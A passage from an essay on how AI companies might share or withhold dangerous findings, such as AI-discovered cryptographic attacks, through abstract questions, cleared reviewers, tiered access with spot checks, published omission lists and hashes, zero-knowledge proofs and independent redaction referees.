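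The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two of the companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this. A pause would also stop the companies from looking for flaws in replacement cryptography. The strongest argument for the NSA's request is that organisations replace cryptography slowly, and somebody has to keep each new attack secret in the meantime.

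The NSA made a similar request after IBM researchers designing a national encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking such ciphers in 1974. The researchers kept the method secret, and it stayed secret until two academics published it about 16 years later. IBM had strengthened its cipher against the attack but couldn't explain how, so many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness. It hadn't, but it had pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by brute force. Several companies now have AI systems working on the same problems, so a secret of this kind is unlikely to last 16 years again.

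### Asking without telling

A team can get some advice without revealing its secret by asking an abstract question. For example, it could ask bankers and hospital managers how much warning they would want before anyone published an attack on the encryption they use. Stimson could have asked diplomats whether a sudden increase in American power would make Japan more likely to accept particular terms. A team could also mix the real scenario with nine equally detailed invented ones, so that nobody knows which is real.

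The outsiders can't check whether the question matches the real situation. The team decides which facts to include, and may leave out an important one without realising it matters. A reviewer who knows the secret should therefore compare the question with the facts before the team sends it, and compare the answers with what the team later does.

Cleared reviewers, who promise secrecy and then see all the evidence, can find mistakes that the team doesn't know about, but outsiders can't check their verdict. The public didn't choose these reviewers, and the reviewers can't test their reasoning on colleagues who lack clearance. Whoever grants the clearance can also withdraw it. Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. An AI company should therefore give up the right to remove reviewers before they finish.

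With tiered access, the team shows different people different amounts. Three reviewers might read everything, fifteen more might see test results but no dangerous methods, and a citizens' jury might get a summary. This keeps the most dangerous details among very few people, but anyone who sees only a summary has to trust it. To test a summary, the jury can pick claims at random for a cleared reviewer to compare with the original evidence. If a tenth of the claims are wrong and the jury picks 20, there is an 88% chance of catching at least one wrong claim. But spot checks can't find claims that the company left out, so the reviewer should also be able to add to the summary. The company has to set this system up in advance. The US government had failed to do so when its advisers wanted to restrict the bird flu papers.

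In November, METR published its conclusions with a list of what was missing. Readers can see which conclusions depend on secret evidence, but not whether the evidence supports them. For its earlier review of the February report, METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep evidence private, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear. A good list would give the reason for each omission and a date for reconsidering it, since most commercial secrets in AI lose their value within a year or two. The reviewers could also publish a hash of the full report straight away, so that when the full version came out, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it.

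Cryptographers have a better option for some questions, because they can prove that they know something without revealing it. Goldwasser helped invent the theory behind such proofs in the 1980s. In a simple version, an outsider would encrypt a random message with a suspect algorithm, or a weakened form of it, and ask the company to decipher it. If the company succeeded, it would show that its attack works and reveal almost nothing about how. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI model is safe, so reviewers still have to read the evidence.

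Under all these methods, the company shouldn't decide alone what stays secret, because it can't be neutral about evidence that might stop its own project. It could instead propose redactions to an independent referee with clearance, who would ask what kind of leak each one prevents and how much harm that leak would do. The referee should withhold a working method for attacking hospitals for as long as the hospitals are vulnerable, but disclose a figure showing that the company has crossed its own warning threshold, even if rivals would like to know it.
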